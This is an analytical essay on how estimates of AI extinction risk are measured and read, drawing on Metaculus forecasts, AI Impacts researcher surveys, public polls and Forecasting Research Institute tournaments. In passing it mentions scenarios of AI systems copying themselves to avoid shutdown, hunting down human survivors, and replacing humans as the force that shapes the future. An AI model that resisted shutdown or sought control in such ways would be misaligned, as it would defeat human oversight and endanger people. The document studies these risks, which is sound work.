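Multiplying three medians does not generally give the median of what individual forecasters believe. Take three people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe and the chance that it would lead to near-extinction:

| Forecaster | AI catastrophe | Near-extinction if it occurs | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Ben | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Chloe | 30% | 20% | 6% |

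The median answers to the two questions are 30% and 20%, which multiply to 6%, but the median of the three people's own estimates is 3%. Multiplying the medians doubles the result here, though with other answers it could halve it. There would be no error if the three people's answers ranked in the same order on both questions.

AI pessimists probably give high answers on both AI questions, which would keep the error small. But someone who mainly fears nuclear war might think a catastrophe likely and near-extinction by AI very unlikely. Without individual forecasts, we cannot tell how much of the old gap came from multiplying medians.

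The 1.8% figure is also much less certain than it sounds. The middle half of forecasts ranged from 10% to 60% on the catastrophe question, from 13% to 54% on whether AI would be the cause, and from 13% to 86% on near-extinction. These ranges come from copies of different ages. Multiplying the low ends of the three ranges gives a 0.2% chance of near-extinction by AI, and multiplying the high ends gives 28%.

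#### Forecasters who want points

Forecasters trying to maximise the points they would live to collect could lower the direct answer, but they should also have lowered the answer on near-extinction. Suppose a forecaster expected a 5% chance of living through near-extinction and a 90% chance of living through a lesser catastrophe. If she believed the answer was 90%, she would maximise those points by reporting 33%. She would report 68% only if she believed 97%. The high answers in 2024 therefore suggest that most people on that question were not forecasting this way.

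### What the median hides

A median can also hide a minority who think the risk is high. One Metaculus question is *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In an undated copy with 70 forecasters, the median was 1% but the mean was 13.2%. The site would have shown the same two figures if 61 forecasters had answered 1% and nine had answered 96%. Those nine could have given any answer from 2% to 99% without changing the median.

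The 1% figure is therefore a reasonable summary of what a typical forecaster on that question thinks. A government estimating expected deaths would need to use the mean, 13.2%, if it gave all 70 opinions equal weight.

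## Surveying AI researchers and the public

Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so nobody knows whom the community prediction represents. Survey organisers try to avoid this problem by listing the people whose opinions they want, writing to all of them or a random sample, and counting how many reply.

Survey results can look very different when respondents select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. When AI Impacts asked published AI researchers nearly the same question in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

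The first reason the paper gives for the gap is self-selection. People who fear that AI will end humanity are more likely than others to attend an event about it, so the 50% is a poor guide even to opinion at Harvard. The surveys also differed in that the Harvard audience chose from a list of ranges instead of writing a number, answered a question with an extra parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", and did so after AI had improved for another two years.

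### Choosing the researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Each time, Katja Grace and her colleagues invited people who had recently published at leading AI venues. They began with the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 added three more conferences and a journal.

Anyone who has published at these venues qualifies, so the organisers cannot pick experts who agree with them. But a person can qualify with a paper on finding tumours in scans and may never have thought about extinction. Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) explains that the leading AI companies, which build the most advanced models, publish less and less at these venues, so the survey probably under-represents their staff.

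In 2023 the team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of these addresses, 1,607 did not work, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 researchers replied, a response rate of 15%. The team had first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team then offered $50 to everyone. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

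### The questions and the answers

Nearly every respondent answered two questions about very bad outcomes. In one, they divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI. The other was about extinction or disempowerment, and each respondent saw one of three randomly assigned wordings.

The three versions of the question received 2,637 answers in 2023, from 95% of participants. Only 655 of those answers were to the version about the next 100 years, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* attributes the mistaken belief that most respondents had skipped the subject to that small number.

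The latest results are from December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general wording. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives a median of 10% for all three versions combined.

| Question | Survey | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
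|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact | 2016 | — | 5% | — | — |
| | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | — |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| | December 2024 | — | 10% | 18.3% | — |
| The same, from "human inability to control" AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | — |
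| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances "within the next 100 years" | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| All three extinction versions together | December 2024 | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

As on Metaculus, a minority of respondents gave very high answers, which pulls the means well above the medians. In December 2024, 26% of the researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 25% or more. A journalist can therefore accurately report the 2023 result as either 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean).

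Random variation in who replied has little effect on these figures. If 1,321 answers varied as much as those in 2023, it would usually move the mean by no more than about 1.2 percentage points either way. The question's wording and the opinions of people who did not reply could matter much more.

### How much the wording matters

In 2023, the narrower question, about failing to control AI, had a higher median than the general question and a higher mean (19.4% against 16.2%). If the wording made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The gap was in the same direction in the 2022 survey, which had far fewer answers.

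In 2023, the question with five outcomes produced a mean probability of only 9% for an extremely bad outcome, compared with about 16.6% across the three versions of the extinction question, though largely the same people answered both. The 9% should have been the higher figure, because it covers every extremely bad outcome, including extinction, and respondents had to assume that very advanced machines would exist.

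One possible reason is that people who have no idea answer the two questions differently. Someone completely unsure may write 50% when asked for a single probability, but when asked to divide 100% among five outcomes, may split it evenly and put only 20% on the worst one. A few hundred such answers could explain much of the gap between the means without moving the medians, which were 5% on most versions.

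Answers to the two kinds of question also moved in opposite directions between 2022 and 2023. The mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, which suggests that researchers had become less worried, but the mean for extinction from AI advances rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

Researchers' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive also depend on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for machines that outdo people at every task to reach certain probabilities. They gave the other half a set of years and asked for the probabilities. The first group forecast a 50% chance in 17 years, and the second in 34. The combined forecast for a 50% chance was 2047 when the question was about every task and 2116 when it was about automating every occupation, though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The gap remained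 in December 2024, when the two dates were 2042 and 2098.

It is also unclear how much of the researchers' 5% or 10% is for extinction itself. AI Impacts included disempowerment to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity's future, even if people remained alive. It concedes in its *FAQ* that extinction may account for only a small part of the total, since some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments.

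### The researchers who did not reply

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey did not take part, which is normal for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% but implied a rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who do not. For example, if worried researchers are more likely to reply, the results will overstate how worried researchers are.

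Some respondents might have left the survey when they reached a question about extinction that they found silly. AI Impacts found little sign of this, because 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the final page, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even if everyone who left or skipped the extinction questions was among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%.

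About 15% of the people who opened the survey closed it without answering anything. They could see only three pages before they had to give an answer, and extinction did not come up until the third.

Most of the researchers who did not respond never opened the survey. The invitation did not mention the extinction questions, but some may have recognised Grace's name or her organisation's and guessed that the survey would include them. In 2022 she tried invitations with different logos, including those of AI Impacts, a research institute known for its warnings about AI, and no organisation. Each version got a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders, but she also changed other parts of the invitations and did not regard this as a careful experiment.

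The team looked up what it could about people who had not replied. Women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate, and those who did respond expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. But women made up only about a tenth of the survey population, so this could not have changed the results much. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher estimates of extinction risk. Their lower response rate would have made the survey's estimate of that risk too low.

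AI Impacts' best check for selection bias was a question about how much respondents had thought about the effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else. Only 10.3% described the subject as a particular interest. Committed AI safety researchers were probably more willing to take part than their colleagues, but there were too few of them to produce the median by themselves.

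This check rules out one kind of bias, but a smaller and more general one would change the result. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. Suppose 17.4% of the invited researchers with this view replied, and only 12.6% of the others did. The overall response rate would still be 15%, but the two views would be equally common among the researchers invited. With any bigger difference in response rates, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%.

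It is hard to say whether a difference of that size exists. In 2024, Grace gave people who declined a link where they could explain why, but only 12 used it. Two said they wanted to avoid what the research might lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down. A better test, which AI Impacts itself suggests, would be to offer some researchers much more than $50. If the extra respondents gave lower estimates than the rest, the published figures would be too high.

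### What changed in December 2024

For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

The median estimate for extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances doubled from 5% to 10% in just over a year, while the mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Most people answer questions like this with round numbers, so the median can jump from one popular answer to the next when only a few of them change their minds. Across the three versions of the extinction question, the share of answers at 10% or higher rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, a small increase but enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

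An increase of four percentage points is more than chance alone would usually produce, so researchers may have become a little more worried. But the response rate had fallen by a third, and the people who stopped replying may have been less worried than those who continued.

The answers also remained far apart. According to the commentator Hanania, a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, half gave 10% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that researchers cannot agree on anything and that an outsider can hardly know what to do with such numbers. The survey still shows that most AI researchers do not regard extinction as absurd, but it gives little help in choosing between 1% and 25%.

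Researchers were just as divided on policy. When AI Impacts asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace had risen from 5% to 9% since 2023. A larger share, 72%, wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

These results were 21 months old when they came out, so they cannot show how researchers reacted to the AI progress of 2025 and 2026 or to Coxon's resignation.

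### Other surveys of researchers

Some surveys of similar researchers have found less concern about extinction. In 2019, another team invited 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 took part. This response rate of about 20% was higher than AI Impacts achieved in 2023. Respondents divided 100% probability among the same five outcomes, and their median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 2%, compared with the 5% that AI Impacts found in both 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues describe their results as broadly in line with earlier surveys, but add that the earlier surveys differ substantially from each other.

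Most other surveys did not produce a probability. In 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. An event can be plausible at 1% or at 50%, so we cannot convert their answers into an estimate of risk. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where AI would eventually take us and 17% were pessimistic, but an optimistic professor could still give extinction a 10% chance.

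Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is apparently the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which AI Impacts criticises for its 4% response rate and for leaving out about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Even if the 3% is accurate, it is compatible with the AI Impacts median, because a researcher may think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 43% thought the same about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals causing a catastrophe.

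In 2023, 55% of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due entirely or largely to misunderstandings of AI research. The surveyed researchers' median estimate for the chance of extinction or disempowerment was at least 5%.

The most recent survey is also one of the smallest. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The figure probably comes from an online survey of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% of them wanted a slowdown, so the rest of Sandle's majority would have wanted development to stop.

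Cybernews asked respondents how plausible it was that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Of the respondents, 30.4% called this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. The survey does not seem to have asked for a probability of extinction, and respondents could choose "very plausible" without expecting a disaster. Someone who expected such a system to arrive by 2031 and to have a 2% chance of killing everyone could reasonably call that a major risk.

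The gap between Sandle's majority and the 34% who preferred a slower pace in December 2024 does not show that opinion swung, because the two surveys used different questions and drew on different groups of researchers. Even if the 103 respondents were a random sample, chance could move a result near 50% by almost ten percentage points in either direction.

### Why a share of the public is not a probability

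Pollsters usually ask the public to choose a phrase instead of a number. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought this somewhat or very likely, and 63% said the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control.

The 53% is a share of people, not the probability that Americans assign to destruction. To get a probability from it, we would have to know what each person meant by their answer, because the same 53% is compatible with very different averages. If everyone in the 53% called a 10% chance of destruction "somewhat likely" and everyone else put the chance at zero, the average probability would be 5.3%. If the first group meant 70% and the others meant 20%, the average would be 46.5%.

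People use phrases like "somewhat likely" very differently. The same person might call a one-in-ten chance of rain unlikely but a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash very likely, because people expect planes to crash far less often than that. Because human extinction would be so bad, many people may call even a small chance of it "somewhat likely".

The worried share also depends on which answers count as worried. Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, the week after Coxon resigned. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026) reports that more than half in every country saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. On average, 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and 25.8% saw a moderate risk, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. Without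 the "moderate" answers, the worried share would fall from well over half to roughly a third.

Public First stated a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, but this covers only chance differences between samples of 2,000 people. It doesn't cover uncertainty about what people meant by "moderate", or about whether a week of alarming headlines had temporarily changed their answers. We also can't tell whether fear had grown since the 2025 YouGov poll, because the two polls offered different answer options.

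Questions about policy are even less useful for estimating risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% might support a slowdown because 1% seems far too high, while someone who puts it at 20% might oppose one because she hopes AI will cure her illness or thinks another country would build the technology anyway.

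Pollsters could avoid some of these problems by asking for a number, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with the public sample that accompanies its expert panel. But the numbers people give can depend enormously on the format they are asked to use.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The researchers who ran the 2022 forecasting tournament tested whether the format of a question changed college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI. Some gave their estimates as percentages. Others first read the odds of a few rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, the second group's estimates were lower by nearly six orders of magnitude.

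If one group's typical answer was 5%, an answer a million times lower would be 1 in 20 million. With eight billion people alive, the first implies 400 million expected deaths and the second implies 400. All the disagreements between superforecasters and AI experts are far smaller than that.

Either format could distort people's answers. Most people think of percentages as whole numbers, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but possible may answer 1% without meaning one in a hundred. To give 1 in 20 million as a percentage, they would have to write 0.000005%. The lightning example may instead push answers too low. Someone who feels that the end of humanity must be less likely than a fatal lightning strike has to answer below 1 in 300,000, even though the two events are unrelated.

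The second group both read the examples and used a different format, so we can't tell from the comparison which change had the larger effect.

AI Impacts doubts that its own results have the same problem. A researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted to write a whole number would presumably put 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also answered 10% or 50%, which are hard to interpret as attempts to express a very small probability. Those who had thought a lot about advanced AI, and had probably seen odds for other rare events, gave similar or slightly higher estimates than those who had not. AI Impacts also says that, as far as it knows, only one experiment has found such a large effect.

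These are good reasons to think that most of the researchers did not mean one in a million. But the first depends on people already having a probability in mind. If many researchers work out an answer for the first time when they read the question, the format could influence the belief itself. A change of format doubled their forecasts of the time until advanced AI arrives, from 17 to 34 years, so training in mathematics evidently doesn't prevent such effects. AI Impacts already assigns different wordings to its respondents at random, so its next survey could measure how much the format matters by having some of them answer the extinction question as "1 in X", with and without the lightning example.

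## Eliciting forecasts from panels of experts and superforecasters

The college graduates in that experiment only filled in a questionnaire, whereas the forecasters in the 2022 tournament itself worked on AI extinction and dozens of other questions from June to October, wrote out their reasons and argued with one another. If time and argument make people's forecasts more accurate, or at least more alike, we would expect to see that in such a tournament.

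*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains why ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to estimating extinction risk. Feedback on accuracy comes too slowly, and it is hard to find nearer events whose outcomes would provide much evidence about extinction. Karger and Tetlock later helped run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also paid participants for persuading others and for predicting what others would say.

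### How the tournament worked

The organisers wanted superforecasters and people with expert knowledge of AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Two analysts used each applicant's publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert, and a third person settled their disagreements. Many of the experts came from effective altruism, a movement whose members often consider human extinction one of the most important problems to work on. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

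The tournament had 59 questions, ranging from the cost of training AI models in 2024 to the number of humans who will ever live. In the first stage, each forecaster worked alone. In the second, the organisers formed separate teams of superforecasters and of experts, and team members could read and criticise one another's reasons. The organisers then merged teams of both kinds, so an AI researcher with a forecast of 10% might have to justify that forecast to a superforecaster at 0.1%. In the last stage, teams read what other teams had argued. People could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

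Participants earned money for staying to the end, for accurate predictions and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers could compare forecasts with outcomes for questions that resolved within a couple of years. They could not do this for extinction by 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring.

### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring rewards a forecaster for predicting the median forecast of another skilled group. Suppose five superforecasters put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 2% and 5%, so their median is 0.4%. Each member of a second group predicts that median without seeing it and loses points equal to the square of their error in percentage points. A forecaster who predicts 0.5% loses 0.01 points, while one who predicts 3% loses 6.76.

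The organisers can pay Ana and Ben the following week, so the rule avoids the problem with rewarding extinction forecasts on Manifold and Metaculus.

The argument that predicting other people's forecasts leads Ana toward the truth is that she knows the other group is skilled, has access to the same evidence and is also being paid to think hard. Her best guess at their answer is therefore the answer she reaches by thinking hard herself. Similarly, if you had to match a stranger's estimate of the height of Mont Blanc without talking to them, you would probably try to work out the real height, because that is the number you could most easily expect you both to give.

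The objection is that people can share a false expectation. Suppose Chloe believes the risk is 20% but expects the superforecasters to say 0.5%. Predicting 0.5% loses her 0.01 points, and predicting 20% would lose her 384. If everyone in both groups expects everyone else to say 1%, they all score best by predicting 1%, whether the real risk is one in a million or one in two. The rule also doesn't reward private knowledge, so an engineer who has seen alarming results from an unpublished test of a new model should ignore them when predicting the answers of people who haven't.

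The tournament reduced this problem by asking people for both their own forecasts and their predictions of other participants' forecasts. Chloe could give 20% as her own forecast and 0.5% as her prediction of the others', and lose almost nothing. But her reciprocal score would depend only on the 0.5%, so she would have no financial reason to think carefully about the 20%, apart from the chance of a bonus for arguing it well. The published estimates of AI extinction risk are medians of people's own forecasts.

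Some evidence supports the method, since people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers also tend to be more accurate on short-run questions. Nobody knows whether this holds for questions that take decades to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who were best at predicting others gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. The top fifth of experts often gave estimates about a tenth of the whole group's.

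These lower estimates deserve more weight if skill at predicting people is a sign of good judgement. But the skill could also come from knowing what most people find reasonable, and someone who has it might be slow to foresee an unprecedented event. Its correlation with short-run accuracy does not show which explanation is right, because most short-run questions turn out as sensible people expected.

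### What the two groups forecast

The table shows the final medians for AI catastrophe and for AI extinction, which in the tournament meant fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
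| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The groups disagreed more, in relative terms, about shorter deadlines. Their forecasts differed eightfold for extinction by 2100, 37-fold for 2050 and 200-fold for 2030. The superforecasters placed more than 90% of this century's risk of AI extinction after 2050, while the experts placed a little over 60% of it there.

The superforecasters and experts disagreed much less about how likely an AI catastrophe would be to cause extinction. Dividing their extinction figures for 2100 by their catastrophe figures suggests a chance of about 18% according to the superforecasters and 25% according to the experts. (Dividing medians is only a rough guide to what individuals believe, for the same reason as multiplying them.) The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as an AI one, at 4%, but put extinction from nuclear war at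 only 0.074%, which implies that fewer than one nuclear catastrophe in fifty would cause extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that this is because people in bunkers or on remote islands could survive a nuclear war, but an AI system could deliberately hunt them down.

Across all causes, the median expert put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Yet people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Knowledge of AI can hardly explain that pattern. Some people seem more pessimistic in general, or more willing to believe in large and sudden changes.

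Doubts about how fast AI would advance probably explain much of the superforecasters' low figure for AI extinction. In a separate questionnaire, their median rose from 0.225% to 1% when the organisers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence, or AI with a comparable effect on society, would arrive by 2070. A single person who gave both answers could not consistently put the chance of such AI arriving by 2070 above 22.5%, because 22.5% of 1% is 0.225%. The 0.225% figure is imprecise, since the same group had given 0.38% for what was supposed to be the same event.

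Forecasters who thought AI extinction unlikely still treated it as a priority. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 extra researchers, among different threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. By the end of the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second only when they imagined spending $50 billion in a world with no existing protection.

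### Why so few people changed their minds

Someone who trusted the superforecasters and the experts equally might put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 1.1%, which is nearly three times the superforecasters' median and about a third of the experts'. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially moved the other in four months of discussion. Even the most active participants seldom changed their minds, and offering money for persuading people made little difference.

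Some participants blame the quality of the discussion. One says that only about a third of his group took part, and that one member thought human extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world. Another recalls forecasters who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, and one who estimated the number of future humans at less than 100. Several doubted that all the superforecasters deserved the title.

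People who tried harder had other difficulties. One participant wrote, in a reply to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, that he had spent about 90 minutes on his first forecast for a single question about pandemics. His teammates often took more than a week to comment, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. He never got to know the dozen or so people on his team, who mostly had anonymous usernames. A second participant had wanted to hold calls because he could not remember ever changing his mind in a comment thread. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out before the end, so some of the people best placed to argue for a high risk missed the most advanced discussion.

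These are the recollections of a few of the 169 participants, and one of them thought the best discussions came late in the tournament. A handful of absurd answers would hardly change a median. Shallow debate is a more serious complaint, because it could have kept both groups from changing their forecasts.

The debate on AI seems to have been shallow. The organisers assigned each person at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more. One superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most would have preferred to spend the time on when AI would become dangerous if people failed to align it, and how quickly it would go from human to superhuman ability. He found that many of his colleagues saw recent progress in AI as another round of the hype that had led to disappointment before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with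 someone who could not see how a machine could ever understand cause and effect until he pointed them to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts have.

The experts' 3% may have been influenced by the organisers' background material on AI, which listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them 5%. A participant who put AI extinction at 22% suspected that others had treated the highest figure on the list, 10%, as the extreme position and had not wanted to go above it. People with no firm view may have stayed close to the listed figures, although the superforecasters saw the same list and gave much lower estimates.

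It is also hard to tell whether the experts were more worried because of what they knew about AI or because of their social circles. Specialists who already fear extinction have more reason than others to spend months on a tournament about it, while the superforecasters were used to forecasting tournaments and needed no such motive. Putting AI experts with no connection to effective altruism through the same process would separate the two explanations, but the tournament had too few experts overall to make this comparison well.

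### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller follow-up on AI risk alone, published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It used adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to work out together why they do. Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two experts, were sceptical about AI risk. The other eleven were experts who were very worried about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in effective altruism had recommended the worried experts.

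The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, writing to one another and talking on video calls. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year (around 1% of its present output).

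The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to anything they had heard during the project. Because the institute chose people for their disagreement, the 20% and 0.12% are not estimates of what AI experts and superforecasters, respectively, think. The two figures are useful for finding out why such a large disagreement can persist after so much discussion.

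Lack of effort is not a good explanation this time, since the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. The institute also judged that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader of the report noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first reason on the worried group's own list, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely. The omission matters because it changes which group seems to be making the more complicated prediction. Sceptics think extinction requires a long chain of unlikely events, while worried participants think survival does.

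#### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates of the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

An invented pair of forecasters shows how much such a question can do. They currently disagree by 19.88 percentage points, and they would respond to the test results like this:

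| Forecaster | Current estimate | Chance of a "yes" by 2030 | Estimate after "yes" | Estimate after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 20% | 50% | 23% | 17% |
| Sceptical | 0.12% | 20% | 0.4% | 0.05% |

A "yes" would widen the gap to 22.6 points. The sceptic's estimate would more than triple, but it would rise by only 0.28 points while the worried forecaster's rose by three. A "no" would narrow the gap to 16.95 points. An outsider who trusted the two equally would give "yes" a 35% chance and would therefore expect a gap in 2030 of

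0.35 × 22.6 + 0.65 × 16.95 = 18.9 points

which is about one point, or 5%, smaller than it is now.

Neither forecaster expects her own estimate to change on average, because a consistent forecaster's estimate already accounts for both answers. The worried one's estimate has a 50% chance of rising by three points and a 50% chance of falling by three. The outsider expects the gap to shrink only because the two forecasters disagree about how likely a "yes" is. If they agree on a crux's probability, resolving it will bring them no closer on average, even if it is important to both of them.

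The results for real participants were similar to those for this invented pair. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that one of the best questions would close the median pair's gap by about 1.2 points out of 22.7, leaving most of the disagreement in place. For at least half the people in each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which is a lot to learn from one event by 2030.

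The groups also wanted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments and said they would respond to demonstrations, such as an AI system seeking power in a harmful way or the development of new lethal technologies. The worried participants cared more about whether researchers were learning to align AI. News about jobs and economic growth, which takes up much of the public debate, would have changed neither group's views much. Both groups found the question of whether their own peers would change their minds highly informative. Relying on peers is sensible if they are well informed, but members of a group may all wait for one another to change their minds first.

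#### What they disagreed about

Both groups expected AI to overtake people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave it a 90% chance and the worried participants 88%. They parted company over what would happen next:

- The sceptics expected a much longer wait before AI far surpassed people at everything, including physical tasks.
- The worried participants thought AI systems would more often develop goals that could lead to human extinction.
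- The sceptics thought it would remain very hard, even for an advanced AI, to kill every last human.
- The worried participants had less confidence that society would respond to the danger in time.

These points reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of most large mammals on new continents after humans arrived, and feared the same for any species that meets a more intelligent one. Each assumption fits some of the past, but neither provides a way to decide which part of the past resembles the arrival of advanced AI.

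The institute also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The median worried participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

Because the date is so late, a forecast that ends in 2100 leaves out most of what the sceptics expected AI to do. Over the next thousand years, they gave a median chance of 30% that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The worried participants gave 40%. This is often the most surprising result to people who think of the sceptics as optimists, but many of the sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

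The longer period only partly explains the agreement, because the thousand-year question also covered more outcomes. If a 30% risk were spread evenly over a thousand years, about 2.7% of it would fall before 2100. The sceptics put the risk of existential catastrophe before 2100 at 0.12%, less than a twentieth of that figure. They must have expected most of the bad outcomes to fall short of existential catastrophe, most of the danger to come after this century, or both.

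### The expert panel in 2026

The tournament and the collaboration did not update their figures after a certain date, but the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people every month. According to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, it has 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer, and the institute weights the public's answers to represent the US population.

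Wave 9 of the survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, three months before Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The experts' overall medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The superforecasters' medians come from *Bloomberg*, insider.gr's Greek account of an article by the news agency. All the figures are for AI catastrophe, not extinction.

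| Group and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

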